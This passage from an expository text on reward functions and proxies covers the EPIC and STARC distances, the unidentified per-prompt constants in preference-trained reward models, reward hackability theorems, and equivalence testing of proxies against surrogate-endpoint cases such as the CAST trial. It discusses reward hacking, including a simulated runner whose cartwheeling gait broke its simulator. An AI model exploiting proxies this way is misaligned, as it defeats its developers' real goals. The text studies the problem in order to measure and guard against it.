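Most of a reward function can be redundant in this sense. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 dimensions. Shaping and redistribution account for 370 of them, leaving 10 × 3 = 30 that can affect the ranking of policies.

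### EPIC and STARC distances

To compare two rewards, we can first change each of them into a standard form that removes the redundant part. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Their standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

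where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′), but it also lowers the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, so the two effects cancel. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constant shifts.

The EPIC distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions. In the two-action case, with both actions equally likely, the standard form is the reward minus its average. The distance is therefore 0 between (1, 0) and (11, 10) and 1 between (10, 11) and (11, 10).

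STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also remove S′-redistribution. One standard form that Skalse and colleagues propose is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states S′ that can really follow, and V(s) is the expected total reward from s under some fixed policy. The next step is to divide each result by its length and measure how far apart they are. The projected angle between rewards is one member of this family, up to constant factors.

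Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose someone moves from one policy to another that scores at least as well on the proxy. The loss of true reward is at most

U × (best attainable true reward − worst attainable true reward) × distance,

where U is a constant. There is always some such move that loses at least a constant L times the same product, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Neither result predicts how much a particular optimiser will lose.

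Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit for EPIC, but it covers only the best policies for each reward and is proportional to the length of the true reward vector. Skalse and colleagues object that this length can be huge even when there is little to gain or lose. For example, the reward (100.01, 100) has a length of about 141, but a policy can gain or lose at most 0.01 per step. Skalse and colleagues also show that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank the policies identically in every environment.

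This disagreement is partly about what the distance is for. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that doesn't depend on how the environment works, so that it would still apply if the environment changed. They point out that no such distance can guarantee a minimum loss, because in some environments all policies earn the same. STARC can guarantee one because it uses the environment's transition probabilities. When all policies earn the same, both rewards have a standard form of zero, so the distance between them is also zero.

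Skalse and colleagues compared the distances in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, using 49,152 pairs of rewards. They measured how strongly each distance correlated with the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the equivalent STARC distance. EPIC therefore works fairly well, at least in small random environments, despite its weaker guarantees.

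*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) defines the distance between two standardised rewards as half the distance between the corresponding vectors of length 1. This equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the rewards. The paper describes rewards about 0.5 apart as roughly orthogonal, but orthogonal rewards have a distance of sin 45°, or 0.71, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. For the student in the previous section, whose exam marks and education were 21.8 degrees apart, the distance would be 0.19.

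### The constant that preference data can't fix

Reward models for language models have the same kind of redundancy. Developers usually train them by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 3 and 1 mean that people choose the first answer 88 per cent of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 101. The developer can add any constant to all the scores for a prompt, and a different constant for every prompt, without changing a single predicted preference.

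We can treat each prompt as a state and each answer as an action. With N prompts and m answers to each, there are Nm scores, and the comparisons leave N dimensions of the score space undetermined. The other N(m − 1) dimensions match the count for policies in an environment.

More comparisons of the same kind can't determine the constants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem, in which several reward functions fit even infinite data equally well. A high score alone therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise describes the zero level of the score as arbitrary for each prompt.

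The constants don't matter if the scores serve only to choose among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n selection picks the same answer whatever the constant is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this is also true of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

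where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. Adding f(x) to the score multiplies this expression by exp(f(x)/β) for every answer to the prompt. The factor cancels when we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

The constants do matter when a developer compares answers to different prompts, for example to choose training data. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 3 and 2, and the answers to another score 1 and 0. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers will keep both answers to the first prompt. If we add 5 to the scores for the second prompt, the developer will keep both of its answers instead, although the ranking within each prompt hasn't changed.

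In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much this matters with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They pooled answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 per cent that each model scored highest. These had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average for its prompt, which they had estimated from separate answers. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33.

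Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, which don't determine the constants. Their losses were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33, so their constants must have contained useful information. This is probably because the same network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt also affects its scores for others. The result also depends on the data, since about a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings is between prompts. If every prompt had equally good answers, the constants could only have made the selection worse.

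Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without it ranked two answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1 per cent against 75.3), but the answers they selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average. A benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt would have given higher scores to the models that were worse at selecting across prompts.

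### When a zero is only nearly zero

The dimension count depends on exact ranks, but real measurements contain errors. If the tutor times the drill with two clocks, the minutes won't be exactly 60 times the hours. A computer will then count them as independent coordinates, even though both measure the same time.

The usual solution is to look at the matrix's singular values. The largest is the greatest length the matrix can give a vector of length 1. The next is the greatest length it can give such a vector perpendicular to the vector that reaches the first maximum, and so on. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In practice, people choose a cut-off and count only the singular values above it, and this count is the numerical rank.

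The choice of units affects this number. Suppose the drill time varies with a standard deviation of half an hour, and the second clock has random errors with a standard deviation of one minute. If the tutor records one column in hours and the other in minutes, the table's singular values, after the average is subtracted from each column, are in the ratio 1,800 to 1. If the tutor converts the minutes into hours, the ratio is 60 to 1. With a cut-off at a thousandth of the largest singular value, the first table has one dimension and the second has two, even though both contain the same measurements. Converting units never changes the exact rank, because it only multiplies a column by a non-zero number.

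The choice of units can also make a real effect look like zero. Suppose d is the number of pages in the workbook instead of its colour, and each page adds 0.01 units of exam skill, so 300 extra pages add as much as three hours of teaching. The combined matrix of goals and proxy now has rank 3, and adding pages is a substantive direction. But the matrix's smallest singular value is about 0.008, compared with 2.7 for the largest, so someone might take it for zero and call the direction indifferent. If the tutor counts pages in hundreds, the smallest singular value becomes 0.73.

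A small singular value means that the goals and the proxy change little per unit of movement in the corresponding direction, but an optimiser may be able to move a long way. It therefore helps to measure each coordinate as a fraction of its realistic range, and each goal in units of the smallest difference anyone cares about. If a singular value is then far below 1, even a move across the realistic range in that direction makes no important difference to the goals.

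Errors in the matrix can also shift each singular value by up to the largest singular value of the matrix of errors. A singular value below this bound in the tutor's estimated matrix of how teaching affects the goals could therefore be either a true zero or a weak effect.

Distances between rewards have the same difficulty. In their STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, using a scale on which equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 2. When they added random potential shaping to the reward, the true distance from the original was 0, but their estimate from samples was 0.90. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the reward was 1.71. They suggest that the estimates were too high because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. The estimates still put the rewards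 in the expected order, so they could show which of two rewards was closer to the original, but not whether a difference was only redundant.

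## Can a harmless direction become harmful later?

Transferring a pound between two savings accounts with the same terms makes no difference to a saver who cares only about the total. If the bank later cuts the interest rate on one account, the same transfer changes how much money the saver will have next year, so an indifferent direction has become substantive. The dimension count in the previous section can't capture this change because it holds the feasible moves and the goals fixed.

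### Adding an option

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give the same score to two policies that differ in true reward.

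Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

The first three options below show a more interesting case.

| Option (x, y) | Proxy x | Goal x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (2, −2), added later | 2 | 0 |

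Among these three options, no move that raises the proxy lowers the goal. The move from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is in the kernel and is substantive, because it leaves the proxy unchanged and raises the goal by one unit. Someone who maximises the proxy may therefore stop at (1, 0) and miss that unit.

Once (2, −2) is available, moving there from (1, 1) raises the proxy from 1 to 2 and lowers the goal from 2 to 0. The proxy and goal are now a hackable pair, although neither formula has changed.

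Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Its owner values the rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. This proxy omits the kitchen but is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. If the owner builds a study and leaves that out of the reward too, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the kitchen and the study, but is worth half as much.

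An optimiser can also discover an option that was already available. Better optimisation of Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulated runner, produced a cartwheeling gait that outperformed earlier gaits by so much that it broke the simulator.

### Why mixing options is enough

The three original options are no longer safe if someone can choose among them at random, because raising the proxy can then lower the goal. Picking (1, 1) with probability 0.6 and (0, 0) with probability 0.4 gives an average outcome of (0.6, 0.6), with a proxy of 0.6 and a goal of 1.2. Switching from this mix to (1, 0) raises the proxy to 1 but lowers the goal to 1.

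Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result about any set that contains some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

The reason is geometric. Expected reward is a linear function of the visit frequencies, so we can represent the proxy and the goal by vectors p and g, after the projection that removes whatever no policy can affect. Suppose neither vector is zero, scale both to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A step in the direction d = p − g changes the two rewards at the rates

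p·d = 1 − cos θ and g·d = cos θ − 1.

Unless θ is zero, moving along d raises the proxy and lowers the goal. An open set always has room for a small step in this direction. For the student who divides her time between past papers, the subject and her phone, d points from the subject to past papers. If she shifts a tenth of her time that way, she gains 0.1 marks per hour and loses 0.1 units of education.

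Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because the policies within any fixed distance of the best score still contain an open set. So do the policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic.

### Finite sets and a correction

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the set of these policies contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues stated that, if at least two policies in a finite set have different visit frequencies, every reward function can be paired with a second one that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, such that the pair is unhackable.

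*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit frequencies not all lie on one line. Without this condition, the options could be (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). A linear proxy px + qy gives these the values 0, p + q and 2(p + q), so it ranks them in the same order as x + y, in the opposite order, or all equally. The same happens with any set of two options.

The proof of the corrected theorem gradually changes one reward function into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they swap places, and the reward function at the first tie is unhackable. With the options (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), we can start from the goal x + y and lower the weight t on y from 1. The values are 0, 1 and 1 + t, so the first tie comes at t = 0, where the reward function is the proxy x. If all the options lie on one line, they all tie at once, which leaves only a trivial reward.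 Otherwise, we can choose a path that avoids this.

The theorem guarantees that some suitable proxy exists, but a school or a developer still has to check whether theirs is one.

### How serious is a reversal?

Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for people's broader values. They also call their definition "arguably too strict" and warn that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition counts tiny reversals and ones that an optimiser would be unlikely to encounter. For example, solving climate change would earn a dishwashing robot little proxy reward and a lot of true reward, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how.

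By this definition, nearly all the random reward pairs that Karwowski and colleagues tested must have been hackable, because the policies could vary continuously. But the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding standard. They call a correlated proxy hackable if maximising it can leave the true reward lower than under the base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Suppose the base policy picks each of the three original options equally often. The correlation between x and x + y is then 0.87, and the goal averages 1. Maximising x among those options leaves the goal at 1 or more, even with mixing, so the proxy is not hackable. If (2, −2) is added, maximising x lowers the goal to 0, and the proxy becomes hackable. The correlation is still 0.87 because the base policy never picks the new option.

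### Changing the environment

Reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can rank actions differently in another. In the earlier example, an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, so a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B is equivalent to a reward of 1 for either. The action averages 1 under both reward functions, so an alternative that always gives 1.5 is better. If the chance of reaching A rises to 0.9, the action averages 1.8 under the first reward function and becomes the better choice. Under the second, it still averages 1 and the alternative remains better.

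In their paper on invariance in reward learning, Skalse and colleagues show that such disagreements can be almost arbitrarily large. Let a and b be the rewards for reaching A and B, and suppose an expert's behaviour has told us that their average, (a + b)/2, is 1. If the chance of reaching A rises by ε, the action's average reward becomes

1 + ε(a − b).

We can't learn anything about a − b from the expert's behaviour. With ε = 0.01, the values a = −249 and b = 251 fit everything we have seen, but lower the new average to −4. In general, we can choose any average for each action whose transition probabilities have changed, and some reward function equivalent to the true one in the old environment will have exactly those averages in the new one.

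*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this as a distance between rewards. For many ways of learning rewards from behaviour, two rewards that fit the same data can be as far apart as possible under new transition rules, however close the new rules are to the old ones. This is a worst case, and when the rules change only slightly, it requires extreme rewards. If we also knew that a and b were between −10 and 10, their difference could be at most 18, and a change of 0.01 in the probability would shift the average by at most 0.18.

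These results also require rewards that depend on the next state. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action avoid this problem, but potential shaping can still cause trouble. Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left to the kitchen or right to the hall. The kitchen has a potential of 5, everywhere else has 0, and γ = 0.9. Shaping then adds 4.5 to the reward for turning left and subtracts 5 from the reward for leaving the kitchen. Because the subtraction comes one step later, it is discounted to 4.5, and the two cancel.

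Suppose a builder swaps the two rooms and the robot keeps its learned reward. Turning left still earns the extra 4.5, but a later loss no longer cancels it. Turning right leads to the kitchen and lowers the reward by 4.5. The reward therefore favours turning left by 9 for no good reason.

Changing the discount factor can have a similar effect. If the rooms stay where they are but γ falls to 0.5, the later deduction is worth only 2.5, so turning left gets an unearned bonus of 2.

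Observing the expert in both layouts would expose the false bonus, because the shaped and unshaped rewards lead to different choices once the rooms have changed places. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier findings that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For each environment, the paper works out which directions in reward space affect the expert's behaviour. Demonstrations in that environment, however many, reveal nothing about the other directions.

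The algorithm first observes the expert in each available environment in turn. It then picks the environment that would provide the most information about the directions that are still most uncertain. In experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A new environment may also depend on a direction that none of the old ones revealed, and more data from the old ones can't remove the resulting error.

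A change in the environment can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares two sets of transition rules under the same reward, such as those of a simulator and the real world. If the set of policies contains an open set, some pair of policies ranks one way in the simulator and the opposite way in reality, unless the two rankings are identical or all policies have the same value in one of the environments.

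Here the size of the disagreement has a limit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the two environments' probabilities for the next state differ by at most δ in total variation, the largest gap in the probability they give to any set of next states. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), measures how many steps ahead the agent effectively plans. As long as it is no longer than

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

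there is no pair of policies for which each environment favours a different one by more than ε. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. Making the simulator ten times more accurate extends it only to about 33.

### Changing the use

Whether an ambiguity matters also depends on what people do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues' invariance paper expresses this with two functions. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be the result someone wants to compute from it. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if

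f(R) = f(R*) always implies g(R) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward.

For a language model, f could be people's preferences between answers to the same prompt, which don't determine a constant that can be added to the scores of all answers to that prompt. The constant has no effect if g only picks the best answer to one prompt. But it matters if a company sends the best answer to a customer only when its score is at least 2, and otherwise passes the question to an employee. If two answers score 3 and 1, the company sends the first. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the first answer ranked highest, but its score is now 1, so the company passes the question to an employee.

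Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that thresholds can transfer badly between datasets. They set a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one part of HelpSteer. For five of their six main reward models, it kept 26 to 35 per cent of the answers in another part, but 46 to 60 per cent of those in HelpSteer2, a later dataset. The constants may not be the only cause, since the two datasets also contain answers from different sources.

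Their experiment with subtracting each prompt's average score isolates the effect of the constants better. On HelpSteer, the subtraction replaced 23 to 50 per cent of the selected answers. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the share of selected answers that passed the strict check fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points.

It is less clear whether worse selection leads to worse models. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data selected with and without the subtraction and detected no difference, but the test was too imprecise to show that the models were equally good.

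### When to test again

A harmless direction needs to be tested again when new options become available, whether through a larger budget, a stronger optimiser or permission to mix existing options. It also needs a new test after any change in the goals, the transition rules, the discount factor or the decisions that people base on the score.

A broken constraint is easier to miss. The tutor in the previous section could include drill minutes in the mark, as a + b/60 + e, because the minutes were always 60 times the hours. If the tutor starts entering the minutes by hand, the redundant direction becomes a spurious one, because a typing error that adds 60 minutes raises the mark by a point without any extra teaching.

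Removing options is safe if the earlier test found that the proxy ranked no two options in the wrong order, because the remaining options keep their order. It may not be safe if the test showed only that the highest-scoring option was good. Suppose three options have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and goal values of 1, 0 and 3. Someone who starts at the first option and maximises the proxy ends at the third, and the goal rises to 3. If the third option is removed, they end at the second, and the goal falls to 0.

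## How can you test which case holds?

The dimension count requires a formula for the goal, and many goals don't have one. An experienced reader can judge how good an essay is, for example, but can't calculate it. For goals like this, we can make outcomes that differ only along one kernel direction and check whether the judgements differ too.

### Matched pairs

Suppose a school marks history projects with a checklist that gives one point for each source a student cites and one for each step she explains in her argument. The total score is the proxy. The goal is good historical work, which an experienced examiner can rate from 0 to 100 after reading a project.

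We first list the feasible moves, which here are the changes students could make to a project. A student could drop an explained step and cite one more source, change the typeface, put the conclusion first, or hand in a scan instead of the printed original. The list should also include changes that students might start making once the checklist decides their marks, because we learn nothing about moves we leave out.

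We then estimate which moves leave the score fixed. People don't always apply a checklist as written, so it is safer to have the usual markers score a few projects before and after each change. If they give only half a point for a source, a student needs two more sources to make up for a missing step, so the kernel direction differs from the one implied by the written rules.

Next, we cross off any move that we know only redescribes the same outcome, such as the scan, which contains the same project. The typeface stays on the list, even if it seems unimportant, because changing it changes the project.

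For each remaining direction, we take a random sample of projects and make a second version of each that differs only in that direction. Both versions need equally careful editing, or the examiner may mark one down for clumsy joins. Some projects should already have high scores, because trade-offs become harder to avoid once students have made the easy improvements.

Examiners then rate each version without knowing its checklist score or the direction we are testing. An examiner who knows that two versions have the same score may give them similar ratings, and one who knows that we suspect a loss may look for it. An examiner who reads both versions side by side can spot the change, so different examiners should read them, or the same examiner should read them some weeks apart. We then subtract the original's rating from the changed version's to get one difference per pair.

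Pairing greatly reduces the number of projects a test needs. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 across projects, but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10. A test that needs 96 pairs would need about 760 projects in each of two unrelated groups. The pairs should come from 96 different projects, because we would learn about only one project if we made all 96 changes to it.

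### Why finding no difference proves little

A significance test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no real difference, but it doesn't limit how often we miss a real one. Suppose replacing a step with a source lowers the true quality by 3 points, and we test 20 pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of 10. The test will detect the loss only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, we will find "no significant difference" and may call a substantive direction indifferent. Smaller samples make this mistake more likely, so a school could defend its checklist by testing very few projects.

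Equivalence testing avoids this by assuming a difference that matters until the data rule it out. We first choose a margin Δ, the smallest average difference that would matter. The hypothesis to reject is that the true difference is Δ or more in either direction. The usual method, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake, uses two one-sided tests. For n pairs with an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s, we require both

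(d̄ + Δ) / (s/√n) > t and (d̄ − Δ) / (s/√n) < −t,

where t is the critical value for a one-sided 5 per cent test, about 1.66 for 96 pairs. As *Equivalence Tests* points out, these are ordinary t statistics, except that we subtract the lower or upper limit of the margin from the average difference.

An easier way to run the same test is to check whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average difference lies wholly inside the margin. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* explains that both one-sided tests succeed exactly when it does. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each one-sided test leaves 5 per cent at its own end.

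Statistics can't determine what the margin should be. *baymedr*, which describes software for such tests, leaves the choice to experts in the subject or to regulators. They should choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any direction passes if it is wide enough. *Accuracy of final canine retraction with and without a palatal power arm*, an orthodontic trial with 18 pairs, set margins of 0.5 millimetres and 1.5 degrees in advance, based on clinical relevance and on how finely the researchers could measure.

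Suppose the history teachers agree that 3 points is the smallest difference that matters. We call a direction indifferent if the 90 per cent interval lies between −3 and 3, and substantive if the 95 per cent interval excludes zero. Otherwise it stays undecided. The table shows three possible results from 96 pairs with a standard deviation of 10.

| Average difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Decision |
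|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.2 to 2.2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Indifferent |
| −1.8 | −3.5 to −0.1 | −3.8 to 0.2 | Undecided |
| −4.0 | −5.7 to −2.3 | −6.0 to −2.0 | Substantive |

With many more pairs, a direction can meet both conditions. For example, 400 pairs with an average difference of −1.2 give a 95 per cent interval of −2.2 to −0.2. The loss is real, so the direction is substantive in the strict sense, but the loss is also smaller than the margin, so the direction is indifferent in practice, at least for moves of the size we tested.

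An undecided direction could still be harmful, so the school shouldn't rely on the checklist in that direction until it has tested more pairs. It should decide in advance how many to add, because adding pairs one by one and stopping once the interval fits inside the margin makes a lucky result more likely.

### How many pairs?

The average of n differences has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is their standard deviation. If the true difference is zero and the averages are roughly Gaussian, a direction passes with probability

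2Φ(Δ√n/σ − 1.645) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For this to equal 80 per cent, Φ must be 0.9, so the expression in brackets must be 1.282. Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² σ²/Δ².

With σ = 10 and Δ = 3, n is 95.2, which we round up to 96 pairs. Estimating the standard deviation from the same data requires about one more pair.

The formula uses 1.282 because an equivalence test can fail at either end of the margin, so the 20 per cent risk of failure has to cover both ends. An easy mistake is to use 0.842, which is the right value for an ordinary one-sided test with 80 per cent power. The formula then gives 69 pairs, but the chance of passing is only about 60 per cent.

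Halving the margin to 1.5 points also raises the number of pairs needed to 381. With the original 3-point margin, if the true difference is 1 point rather than zero, 96 pairs give only a 61 per cent chance of passing, and raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 155 pairs. With 30 pairs or fewer, the 90 per cent interval is wider than the full range from −3 to 3 points, so no result can show that a direction is indifferent.

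### Testing several directions

If you test ten harmless directions with independent tests at the 5 per cent level, you will wrongly flag at least one of them 40 per cent of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide the level by the number of tests, so that each test runs at 0.5 per cent.

The equivalence tests need the same correction only if we plan to make a separate claim about each direction. To claim that all ten directions are indifferent, we can test each at 5 per cent and require every one to pass. A direction that really exceeds the margin has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance of wrongly making the joint claim is no higher. But if we plan to treat each direction that passes as safe, even if others fail, there are up to ten opportunities for a mistake. The correction then lowers the threshold to 0.5 per cent per test, and each direction needs 166 pairs.

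The joint claim is also hard to establish when it is true. With 96 pairs per direction, ten harmless directions all pass only 11 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 172 pairs per direction.

Directions that are harmless alone may add up to a serious loss. If each of ten changes lowers a project's quality by 2 points, each is within the margin, but a student who makes all ten could lose 20 points. Changes can also interact. Suppose a project presents its evidence in both a table and the text. Replacing either one with other material that scores the same does little harm, but replacing both removes the evidence. Ten directions form 45 pairs, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. It makes sense to test the combinations of changes that experts expect to interact, along with a few versions that make all the changes at once.

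### Prentice's criterion

If we can't make matched pairs and have only records of past outcomes, we can compare outcomes that happened to get the same score. For students with exam skill x, understanding y and a score of m = x + y, the difference k = x − y is a kernel coordinate, which locates a student among those with the same score. If the goal is x + 3y, it equals 2m − k, so at a fixed score, each extra unit of k lowers the goal by 1. If the goal were independent of k among students with the same score, the kernel direction would look indifferent.

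Medical researchers face this question with surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as tumour shrinkage, that stand in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. A surrogate can make a trial much smaller and shorter. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement deserves the name only if a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. His main condition can be written

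P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true endpoint, S is the surrogate's history so far and Z is the treatment. Patients with the same surrogate history must face the same risk whichever treatment they received. Here Z plays the part of the kernel coordinate.

If the condition holds, then the overall risk under a treatment is

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S) P(S | Z),

where the sum covers all values of S. The treatment appears only in the last factor, so if it has no effect on the surrogate, it can't affect the true endpoint. For the reverse inference, the surrogate must also predict the true endpoint, and the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out in the average risk.

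The condition applies only to the treatments being compared. Prentice points out that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, smoking habits could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of educational programmes, but not in a comparison of drugs meant to prevent the disease.

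The condition is also hard to meet. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in studies of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it excludes carry hardly any risk of death, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk of death whether or not they had screening.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his condition. He cited a large trial in which one group ended up with clearly better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the other, but without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that a risk factor may have to stay low for a long time before patients get the full benefit, and that this benefit may never make up for the earlier damage.

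### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that patients with these ventricular arrhythmias have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress the arrhythmias, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or severely symptomatic. More than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although nobody had yet tested whether suppressing the arrhythmias prevented deaths.

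An earlier pilot study compared four drugs, including encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry page for the later trial, the pilot's 500 patients were too few to show whether any of the drugs affected mortality. If the five groups were equal, each had about 100 patients. At the death rates the main trial later found, about eight patients would have died in a drug group and three in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

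The main trial, described in its *Preliminary report* (1989), recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. In 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, portable heart recordings confirmed that one of the three drugs had suppressed the extra beats, at least at first. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to either the drug that had worked or a placebo.

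After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Fleming and DeMets add that later results also showed a higher risk of death with moricizine.

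These results are incompatible with Prentice's condition if fewer extra beats always mean a lower risk. Under the condition, risk depends only on the surrogate, so suppressing the beats would have reduced deaths. The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the number of extra beats didn't reflect. In terms of the kernel, the drugs caused one change that improved the proxy and another, harmful change that left it unchanged, and the harm outweighed any benefit.

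Researchers should be careful about applying the result to other patients or treatments, because a surrogate that fails or succeeds in one setting may not do so in another. The *Preliminary report* left open whether the result held for other people who might receive such drugs. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines later extended the warning to other drugs of the same class and to other forms of heart disease without relevant data. The trial's patients had survived a heart attack, often recently, at a time when few had procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

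Fleming and DeMets list four ways a surrogate can fail. The surrogate may not be among the causes of the outcome, so changing it doesn't change the outcome. The disease may harm patients through several pathways, while the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate. The treatment may act on a pathway that the surrogate doesn't reflect. Or the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. Fleming and DeMets consider this last possibility the most important, but they admit that, even in hindsight, they can only speculate about which one explains a given failure.

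Cholesterol trials show that treatments can improve the same surrogate but have different effects on mortality. In a meta-analysis of 50 trials, various treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent. But deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and overall mortality rose by 1 per cent. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total mortality by 30 per cent. Averaging over many treatments can therefore hide that some are much better than others, even if all of them improve the surrogate.

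### What a passed test leaves open

Researchers usually check Prentice's condition by testing whether the treatment still predicts the outcome after they adjust for the surrogate. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, explain why this test can rule out a bad surrogate but can't validate a good one. A non-significant result may only mean the trial was too small, as with the 20 pairs of history projects.

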